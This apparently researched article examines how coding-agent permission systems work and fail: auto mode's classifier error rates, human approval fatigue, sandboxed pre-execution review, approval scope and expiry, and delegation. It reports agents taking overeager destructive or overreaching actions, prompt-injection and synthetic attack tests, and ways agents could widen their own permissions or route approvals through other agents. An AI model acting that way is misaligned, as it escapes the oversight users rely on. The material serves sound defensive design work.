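How often this would matter depends on what a project's files control. Editing application code usually has no effect on a production system until somebody deploys it, and a deployment command would go to the classifier. But some projects store server configuration or data pipeline inputs as ordinary files, and another program may soon act on a change to them. A developer can add an ask rule for edits to such files.

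The coverage gap explains only part of the result, because the classifier also allowed most of the unsafe actions it did review. It seemed more likely to block broad commands than precise ones with the wrong target. Auto mode allowed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide and loosely described group. Some of that difference came from the mix of tasks, but the pattern makes sense for a classifier that doesn't see tool results. A reviewer can tell from the command alone that deleting ten branches looks risky, but has to know whose branch it is to spot the risk in deleting just one.

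Higher stakes mainly made auto mode block more actions, both safe and unsafe. It allowed 74.7% of unsafe actions in high-impact environments, compared with 88.1% in low-impact ones, but the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation instead of denying a high-risk action when it may well be authorized. That would move doubtful cases from the refuse tier to the ask tier, where the user can supply the missing information.

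The researchers deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, which ordinary requests seldom do, so these error rates are not estimates for everyday coding. In real internal use, Anthropic found that 17% of dangerous actions were allowed and 0.4% of harmless ones were blocked, though the 17% comes from only 52 cases. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to different workloads, not to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

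However, the high miss rate may have had less to do with vague wording than with how close the wrong targets were to the right ones. Auto mode allowed 80.8% of unsafe actions under the most explicit requests and 87.8% under the vaguest, with the lowest rate, 72.7%, in between. The researchers drew no conclusion from this irregular pattern.

The test was also small, covering one agent model and one run of each scenario. A human annotator agreed with the judging model on 44 of 50 sampled actions. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on and 29.7% without any permission checks, a difference of about four tasks that could easily be chance. The results are for auto mode in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since then.

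### How a push changes tier with its destination

The same command can also belong in different tiers. Anthropic points out that a Git push may be harmless or a leak, depending on its destination. If the agent pushes a team's private code to a public repository, anyone can read it. The command for a harmless push may be nearly identical, because a short name such as `origin` can stand for any address.

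Auto mode therefore considers the destination and the content of a push. Anthropic documents these defaults:

| Push | Default treatment in auto mode |
| :- | :- |
| To a working branch or main, in the current repository | Allowed |
| To a branch whose name suggests deployment, such as `production` or `release` | The classifier judges it separately, including as a possible deployment |
| A force-push | Blocked unless the user specifically asked for it |
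| A push that would put a secret in the repository | Blocked |
| To a repository outside the trusted list | Treated as a possible leak |

Anthropic's classifier trusts only the remote addresses that were in place when the session started. It treats any address the agent adds or changes later as external, so the agent can't make a destination trusted by renaming it.

The data's sensitivity matters as well as its destination. A private repository is an acceptable place for confidential code, but being private does not make it acceptable for passwords or personal data.

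The default for main shows why an organization may need to adjust the tiers. Asking before a push to main may not be worth the interruption if the team can easily revert a bad change, because the possible loss is small. But some teams' servers automatically install whatever reaches main, which makes the same push a production deployment. Those teams should add an ask rule for pushes to main, because the branch name doesn't indicate that a push will deploy.

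### Judging a command by its effects

The text of a local command can reveal even less. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common way to remove old build files and recompile a program. The command runs instructions from the project's Makefile, which may delete only the build folder in one project but the source code and Git history in another. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

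The Caper system runs a command before the reviewer decides whether to approve it. Caper first saves a snapshot of the agent's container, then runs the command there with the network off and withholds the output from the agent. A tracing program records what the command does, and Caper condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of protected data. The reviewer, a model, compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

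In the earlier calculation, this lowers *L* because Caper can undo the command, and should raise *d* because the reviewer no longer has to guess what the command does.

The researchers tested this with 102 tasks in which a seemingly harmless tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless version of the tool. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Reviewers that relied on the text tended to block both a dangerous command and its safe twin. Giving the reviewer a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not false blocks, while showing it the observed effects reduced both.

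The gap was smaller on a separate benchmark of 682 tasks, which Wu and colleagues did not design to hide the harm inside tools. With Caper, 6.7% of those tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% for the best of the other systems. One of the six systems was auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its results are weak evidence of how the version Anthropic's customers use would perform.

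Caper can undo only what happens inside the container. It can report that a command tried to connect to the production database, but it can't run a deletion there to see which rows it removes and then restore them. It also can't undo a push to a remote repository. For both actions, the harness has to choose the permission tier before anything runs, based on the destination, the credential and what the user asked for.

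## How well people and models judge approval requests

Sending an action to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer can tell a bad request from a good one. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

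The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

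If every action needed the consent of both reviewers, adding the person would raise the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught 13.6% of commands overall, so if their mistakes were independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, not 6. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognize too, which makes a person a weak second key in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.

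Letting the person overrule the classifier would be much worse. People in the experiment approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, or 85%. If a harness let people make the final decision on each blocked command, and they decided the same way, only 137 would stay blocked. People would probably check a command more carefully if they knew a classifier had just blocked it, but the experiment didn't test that.

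The human detection rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, so part of the fall could be because testers who click quickly see more prompts and are overrepresented late in sessions.

Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, though. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may not have read or understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened to a test machine.

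### How far the experiment applies to real projects

The 13.6% may underestimate what people catch in their own projects. A developer who recognizes the name of the production database has a strong reason to refuse a deletion, while a tester in an environment somebody else built for a study has much less to lose. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

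Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the same sessions, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. This matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have blocked all 1,053 commands.

Clearly dangerous commands are probably among the easier ones for a classifier to judge. Auto mode's classifier allowed 70% of the unsafe actions it reviewed in Ji and colleagues' stress test, where the hard part was working out which job or branch the user meant.

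Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it presents auto mode as a way to leave its models running for hours. But only a very large bias could reverse a gap of 75 percentage points. If developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects as the testers did, they would still catch only 41%. Willison, who is often skeptical of claims about agent security, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, though he pointed out that it still missed 11%.

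### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. It had given the figure as 93% in its March article on auto mode, and doesn't explain the difference.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous requests approves 99.9% of all requests, barely less than the 100% approved by someone who never reads them. Users actually refuse 3%, which in this example would be thirty times the number of dangerous requests. Most refusals would then have some other reason, such as the agent taking the wrong approach to the task.

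Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with the rate for plans Claude presents for approval, 39% of which users reject. This shows that users are willing to say no. But a plan covers a whole task and can be wrong in many ways, and rejecting it is an ordinary step in revising it. A command to run the tests gives the user little to object to, so some of the difference between the 39% and 3% rejection rates would exist even if users read plans and commands with equal care.

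A plan also explains its purpose in ordinary language, which makes it easier to compare with what the user wanted. But the agent may later do something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Even if the user has approved the plan, a deletion that the agent proposes later still needs its own check.

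People who approve nearly everything may still supervise the agent in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often.

Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue because they show people choosing not to be asked. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* gives a first-person account of often not understanding what Claude Code wanted to do or why, getting annoyed at repeatedly approving commands, and starting to give it blanket permission for many common ones.

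*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Actions ran with automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports involved both problems. The reports don't measure how often either problem occurs in ordinary use, but they suggest that a tired user's decision to stop reviewing may matter more than a mistake on any single prompt.

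### Studies from outside the companies

People did considerably better in an independent experiment that described actions in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Each description included the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

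Their decisions also varied with the action. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 allowed a public post announcing that the user was traveling.

The 59.6% is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the wording is only one possible reason. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants often had reason to say no. Sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, and the actions were everyday ones that needed no technical knowledge. The result shows that people can judge some requests reasonably well, but rewriting a shell command in plain English might not quadruple detection.

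In a second group, a model allowed eight actions on its own and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. This cut the questions by almost half, yet participants blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, no more than the group that answered all 18. The session was probably too short for fewer questions to reduce fatigue much.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreach that those rules sent back to them. Yan added people to this group after random assignment ended, so this comparison is less reliable than the other two. People in all three groups reported high control, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor indicator of how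 much overreach someone stops.

Two surveys of software practitioners found similar habits. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported.

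About 77% of respondents check more carefully when a request would write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention, provided the prompt makes clear that something will be deleted.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

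Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make people more careful, though it doesn't show that knowing about the risks makes them less so. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) less often approved four kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

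These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, careless answers and suspected bots. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) observed actual decisions, but about agents' code rather than their actions. Among reviewers whose approval rate for agents' pull requests changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more approving and 35% became less so. Their scrutiny also declined, and the paper favors habituation over justified trust as the explanation.

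### The classifier's error rates

A classifier doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes of its own. In an article dated 25 March 2026, Anthropic reported results for auto mode's two stages, a fast filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags:

| Test set | Error | Filter alone | Both stages |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
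| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage lets dangerous actions through more often but removes about 95% of the false blocks. With the filter alone, the harness would stop the agent on about one harmless call in twelve.

The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on about nine misses among 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample is also selective. Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch.

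In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it classified a force-push as destructive but treated "clean up the PR" as permission for one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand. This is consistent with the August experiment, which compared auto mode with what the testers actually did. A careful reviewer may still do better than auto mode, but the experiment suggests such reviewers are uncommon.

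### Why most blocks are false alarms

Even a low rate of false blocks produces many of them when dangerous actions are rare. Let *p* be the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the share of dangerous actions the classifier misses, and *f* the share of harmless actions it blocks. The share of blocks that are correct is then:

*p × (1 − m) / [p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f]*

Anthropic doesn't publish how many of the actions its agents propose are dangerous, so this example assumes 100 in 100,000. With Anthropic's March figures, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 83 of the roughly 483 blocks, or about one in six, would be correct. With the fast filter alone, about one in 90 blocks would be correct.

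The result depends heavily on the invented rate of dangerous actions. If one action in 100 were dangerous, about two thirds of the blocks would be correct. The uncertainty about the 17% miss rate matters much less, because any rate between 9% and 30% leaves the share of correct blocks between 15% and 19%.

If the harness asked the user about every action it blocked, five out of six questions would be about harmless actions, and users would soon learn to approve the requests. Auto mode avoids this by returning most blocks to the agent.

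Having a person check what the classifier allows would work even less well. In the example, the classifier allowed about 99,500 actions, of which 17 were dangerous, or roughly one in 5,900. A person is unlikely to stay alert through that many harmless requests to find a dangerous one.

### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval using the flagged Claude Code sessions it had rated for severity. The sessions, from May and June 2026, came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting production rows, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

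Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flagged each kind. Hypothetically, if each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which ended in serious harm, and the systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode had prevented nothing. Anthropic doesn't publish the counts that would rule this out. Auto mode was also optional at the time, and people who turned it on may have worked on different projects from those who didn't. The comparison therefore adds only modest support for the view that auto mode is safer.

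Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in a two-week pilot with Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. When Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

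The result on unseen attacks is the useful part, because it suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it had received. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the stronger classifier also blocks more harmless actions. At the base rate in the earlier example, even a small rise in the false-block rate would add more false blocks than catches. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

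Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested Claude Code and Codex for Anthropic by attempting prompt injection in 72 scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

The zero is weak evidence about auto mode's reviewer, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Claude models with no reviewer. The Codex results are more informative. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rate was about 70% lower with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved prompt injection, and doubted that any version of auto mode could protect users from some malicious packages.

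### How many questions to ask, and about what

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that agents need human decisions, even though they consider current approval prompts badly designed. Their best argument is that some requests are ambiguous in a way no model can resolve, because only the user knows the missing fact. If a developer says "cancel my job" and two jobs have similar names, a better classifier won't reveal which one the developer meant.

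Their argument from industry practice is weaker. They report that none of the 21 agent products they surveyed as of April 2026, including Claude Code, used a model to check actions against the user's intent. But in March Anthropic had already described auto mode, which does this. They also rate runtime approval as a strong guarantee because every sensitive action waits for a person's consent, but Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

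The argument about ambiguity nevertheless fits the classifier's record. Auto mode was much better than people at recognizing a dangerous command, and most of the misses Anthropic examined in March were mistakes about what the user had agreed to. It therefore makes sense to let the model judge whether a command is dangerous and ask the user whether they want its result. A prompt like "Allow this command?" leaves the user to judge the danger, which people did badly in the experiment. The prompt could instead describe the result, as in "Delete the 412 customer records created before 2024 from the production database?", because the user knows whether they want that and the classifier can only guess.

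Developers seem to want questions of this kind. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Their most common reason for interrupting an agent was that it had misunderstood the task (65%), compared with 34% for a risky or destructive command.

No study has established how many questions a person can answer well. Anthropic's experiment measured detection at only two points, and it was already poor at the first. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of 10,000 Codex actions needed approval. At that rate, a developer would reach the fiftieth prompt after about 700 actions. If the harness asked the developer only about those of the model reviewer's seven denials that depended on the developer's wishes, the developer would see at most seven questions in 10,000 actions.

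Yan's second group suggests that reducing the number of approval prompts is not enough by itself. Removing prompts is also risky if the harness doesn't replace the protection they gave. Anthropic's reported 84% cut in prompts came from a sandbox, which still limits the actions that no longer need approval. A blanket permission also removes prompts, but without adding any such limits.

For the agent fixing a failing test, a model could review the package download. The developer would then have to answer at most two questions, about the push to main and the deletion, with the branch or the affected rows named in the prompt.

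An organization that relies on such questions can't tell from the approval rate whether people read them. *Habituation at the Gate* suggests flagging long runs of approvals for a second look, but when one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful reviewer will also approve many requests in a row. A harmless decoy prompt, like the ones in Anthropic's experiment, would test attention directly.

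## What one approval covers and how long it lasts

When a developer approves a package download, the harness runs it. The same yes may also let the agent download other packages without asking, perhaps weeks later and for a different task. To see how far it extends, it helps to treat each approval as a grant, a recorded permission with five fields:

- Action: what the agent may do, such as install a package.
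- Target: what it may do it to, such as one named package from one registry (a server that hosts packages).
- Access added: what the agent can now reach that it couldn't before, such as a network connection to the registry.
- Duration: when the permission ends, or how many times the agent can use it.
- Grantor: who gave the permission, which could be the developer, an administrator, a model reviewer or another agent.

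The developer can see the action, and usually its target, in the command on the screen. The answer they choose sets how long the approval lasts and can extend it to more targets. The harness's design determines how much access comes with the approval.

### Once, this session and always

OpenAI lets Codex users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. According to Anthropic, a "don't ask again" approval in Claude Code lasts until the session ends for file edits, but is permanent within the project for shell commands.

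Suppose the agent tries to add a package to a JavaScript project by running `npm install` followed by the package's name. The table is based on the assumption that a lasting approval covers every `npm install` command, not just the one for that package.

| Answer | Other downloads in today's session | Downloads in a new session tomorrow |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Once | The harness asks again | The harness asks again |
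| This session | Any package, without asking | The harness asks again |
| Always | Any package, without asking | Any package, without asking, whatever the task |

The assumption is realistic for Claude Code. When it asks for permission to run `npm test`, it offers to stop asking about `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any text. Anthropic says Claude Code normally saves such a rule in a settings file at the root of the repository, and the rule then applies to later sessions in any subfolder or worktree. If a planted instruction tells the agent tomorrow to install a malicious package, the developer's approval from today already covers the command.

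Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. The developer can therefore see its scope, but has to notice when an asterisk extends the approval from one package to all packages. If the agent joins several commands in one line, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each command that needs approval, up to five, rather than one rule for the whole line.

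Approving the download once permits only that download, but the package stays on the machine, and its code may run again whenever the tests run.

A session can also keep its permissions after the user has stopped paying attention to it. When Michael and Roesner tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder after granting it. New sessions started without that access, but old ones stayed in the app's history and still had it when the researchers reopened them.

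A model reviewer can also apply a single approval too broadly. Anthropic found that auto mode's classifier allowed some dangerous actions after the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic writes that "one approval isn't a pattern", but the classifier treated the earlier approval as consent.

Wang and colleagues argue that "always allow" clicks and session-wide approvals only widen an agent's scope, because no product has a principled way to shrink it. Some products let users shrink it by hand. Claude Code, for example, lists its saved rules in a menu, and removing one takes effect from the agent's next tool call, but the user has to remember that the rule exists. Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions.

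### Rules that allow almost anything

Permission to run any Python program is in effect permission to run any command, because a Python program can delete files, open network connections and start other programs. A rule such as `python *` specifies the interpreter but lets the agent choose the code. The agent can write a new script in one step and run it in the next, and the harness will allow it without human approval because the command matches the rule.

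Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had handwritten a rule allowing shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which run whatever code the agent gives them. If all three figures are shares of active users, as the wording suggests, about 97% of the people who had written a rule had at least one that allowed nearly everything. The share of users with a handwritten rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The figures don't measure how often agents used these permissions.

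Auto mode suspends broad approval rules, including those that allow all shell commands, wildcard rules for interpreters, and rules for package managers' run commands. Anthropic describes its list of these rules as a best effort that will inevitably be incomplete. The suspended rules return when the user switches to another mode, so a developer who leaves auto mode to review commands personally may find that a restored rule lets Python commands run without review.

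Some rules cover more than they appear to. Devbox, a tool that sets up a programming environment, runs whatever command follows `devbox run`, so a rule for `devbox run *` also covers a command that deletes the project. Anthropic recommends including the inner command in the rule, as in `devbox run npm test`. Similarly, OpenAI recommends that Codex users write a rule for `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, rather than for all `python` or `curl` commands. It warns that broad rules often remove the boundary that its model reviewer is meant to protect.

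Even a precise rule restricts only the text of the command. For example, `npm test` runs whatever test script the project currently defines, and an agent with write access to the project can change that script.

### Leaving the sandbox or adding one opening

A developer can allow the package download in Codex in two ways, which differ in the access they add. One is to approve running the command outside the sandbox. The download and any installation scripts in the package can then use the developer's full permissions, so they could read saved passwords or connect to any server, although the task needed only the registry.

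The other way is to keep the command inside the sandbox and add the registry to the list of allowed hosts. The installation scripts can then reach the registry but still can't write to the developer's home folder. OpenAI notes that the host rules also cover any programs the command starts.

Adding an allowed host gives less access than letting one command run outside the sandbox, but it covers more commands and usually lasts longer. A one-time approval ends with that command, while every later command can use the allowed host until somebody removes it. A one-time approval may be acceptable for a single download from a trusted source. If the agent needs the registry every day, allowing the registry's host is much safer than a standing rule that runs every `npm install` outside the sandbox.

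Folders work the same way. Making a single scratch folder writable adds little access, but the sample configuration in OpenAI's account of how its staff use Codex makes all of `~/development` writable. If a developer keeps every project there, an agent working on one could edit all the others without asking.

### Binding an approval to what will run

The narrowest grant covers one exact action and expires when the agent uses it. A harness can enforce such a grant in five steps:

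1. Record the full call, including the contents of any script it will run.
2. Compute a digest of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the record changes.
3. Show the reviewer a description generated from the record, and attach the approval to that digest.
4. Recompute the digest just before running the action, and refuse if it no longer matches.
5. Mark the approval as used, so that a second identical call needs a new one.

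*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares agent approvals with the European rules for remote payments, which tie the payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either cancels the code.

Existing agent software often falls short of that standard. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes (the software that runs an agent's actions) and could measure this property in eight. In four of those eight, what ran could change after the approval. By their reading, none of the ten produces an approval record that an outsider could verify, so after an accident, outsiders may have to take the operator's word for what the grantor field says.

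Two other designs cover parts of the sequence. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that stores a snapshot of the call when it reaches the gate and resumes from that snapshot after approval, so the parameters can't change while the reviewer decides. The agent can work on something else in the meantime. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that authorizes one exact action and records the permission as used before the action runs.

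The third step matters because an agent's own account of an action may leave something out. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as reviewers. With a description generated from the call itself, the models caught 98% of attacks, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how much the change would help people.

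Even an exact approval can allow a step toward something the user has forbidden. Suppose a developer tells the agent not to send customer data outside the company. The agent asks to export a table to a file called `report.csv`, and an hour later it asks to email `report.csv` to a contractor. Both requests are accurate, and the developer might approve each. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that the approval prompt quote the user's restriction and state the combined effect of the new action and the relevant earlier ones. The prompt for the email would show that the attachment contains customer records.

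### What exact approvals changed in a test

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured what exact, single-use approvals add to other controls. In Jing's system, one component drafts an action, a second decides whether to permit it, a third runs it, and a fourth audits the log. The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous action, 31 attempts to alter an action after approval or misuse the approval itself, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file.

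Jing ran eight variants, from an agent with no controls to the complete system. Most neighboring variants differ in several ways at once, but the last two each add a single mechanism to the one before. The table shows those two below the variant they build on:

| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Altered or misused approvals blocked | Legitimate tasks refused |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| All four components | 30.8% | 61.3% | 0% |
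| Plus a check of the exact file contents before running | 30.8% | 90.3% | 0% |
| Plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 90.3% | 11.1% |

With no controls, 98.3% of the disguised attacks succeeded.

The content check blocked nine more of the 31 approval attacks without refusing any legitimate task. It made no difference to the disguised attacks, because those actions were already dangerous when the gate permitted them and nobody altered them afterwards. A separate change, which made each approval valid only once, raised the share of blocked replays (attempts to reuse an old approval) from 77.8% to 100%.

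All of the lost usefulness came from the sandbox, which refused six of the 54 legitimate tasks. With so few tasks, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. Jing attributes the refusals to a mismatch between the two controls, since the gate allowed writes to folders that the sandbox did not. Matching their settings should avoid some of the refusals, though it might mean letting the sandbox allow more writes.

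The sandbox results are less certain than they look in the table, because they come from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, five of 66 (7.6%) took effect. That is close to the model's overall prediction of 7.7%, but its prediction for those 66 attacks was only 3.0%, and the ones it predicted would take effect were not the ones that did. Jing's direct comparison of 88 attacks with and without the real sandbox is more convincing: 45 ran only when it was off, and none ran only when it was on.

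The study doesn't measure how well a reviewer decides. Its main figures are based on the assumption that every approval request is granted, as if the agent were approving itself. Jing also designed both the system and the attacks, and ran everything on one Windows machine. The results support exact, single-use approvals as a low-overhead protection against one kind of failure, and show that these approvals can't replace a sandbox.

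### Asking every time

NVIDIA's red team wants a person to confirm each instance of any action that would break the sandbox's default limits, even though this means more prompts: "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." In its example, a user lets the agent change the terminal's startup file for a good reason. If the harness remembers that approval, a planted instruction can later get the agent to add malicious code to the same file without anyone seeing a prompt.

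The usual reply is that repeated questions exhaust reviewers. Wang and colleagues note that a single task such as "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code. Approval fatigue sharply reduced detection in Anthropic's experiment, so the fiftieth fresh confirmation may protect very little. Exact approvals don't solve this. When an agent flooded the approval system that Kodathala and colleagues built, a simulated human approver let the attack through 45% to 60% of the time.

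NVIDIA's position is less demanding than the quotation suggests. NVIDIA also warns that users stop reading prompts, and it wants manual approval to be a rarely used fallback. The agent can read and write in its workspace without asking, except for configuration files, and an organization can approve specific operations in advance, such as reading one key file that a tool needs. Such an approval is a standing permission, as an "always" click is, but the organization sets it as policy and limits it to one operation, whereas a user clicks "always" to answer a prompt in the middle of a task.

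*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a deployed system for scientific computing with agents, divides actions in a similar way. Agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without a prompt, but the system always asks before they write anywhere else in the home folder. Without that prompt, an agent could change its own permissions by editing a startup file or its own configuration. Asking every time is practical because an agent should seldom need to change those files.

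Package downloads are harder because they are both frequent and risky. A grant with explicit limits would suit them better than either extreme. Kodathala and colleagues define a grant that covers an action only if it matches every detail the user approved, except those the grant explicitly leaves open within a stated bound. The grant also has a maximum number of uses and an expiry time. With one approval, the developer could allow up to ten downloads from one registry before six o'clock, limited to packages on the project's existing list. The approval options that Anthropic and OpenAI describe for their coding agents don't include a count or an expiry time, so a developer who wants to stop answering prompts has to approve something broader.

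### Handing work to a second agent

An agent can pass part of its task to another agent, and the approval may go with it. If the developer approved one download of one package, the second agent should receive at most that permission. It should not get a different package, extra access or more time. If the first agent has already used the approval, it has no permission left to pass on.

The first agent has no authority to add to its permission when it delegates, because the grantor field lists the developer. If delegation could enlarge a grant, an agent whose request the developer had refused could get the same result by assigning the job to another agent. Delegation can also enlarge a grant by accident, as when the agent summarizing invoices failed to pass on its read-only restriction and the finance agent made a payment.

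NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* puts the limit in the environment, so it doesn't depend on what one agent tells another. Each subagent runs in its own restricted environment, which caps its permissions, and the coordinating agent's environment is restricted too. Signs of risk can reduce an agent's authority but never increase it, and permissions should expire sooner as the risk rises.

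Agents should not be able to choose one another as reviewers either. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, separation of duties works because people can't approve their own requests, but agents can get around that by routing requests through each other. Codex's Auto-review also has one agent approve another's requests, but the user's configuration, not the requesting agent, determines the reviewer and its policy.

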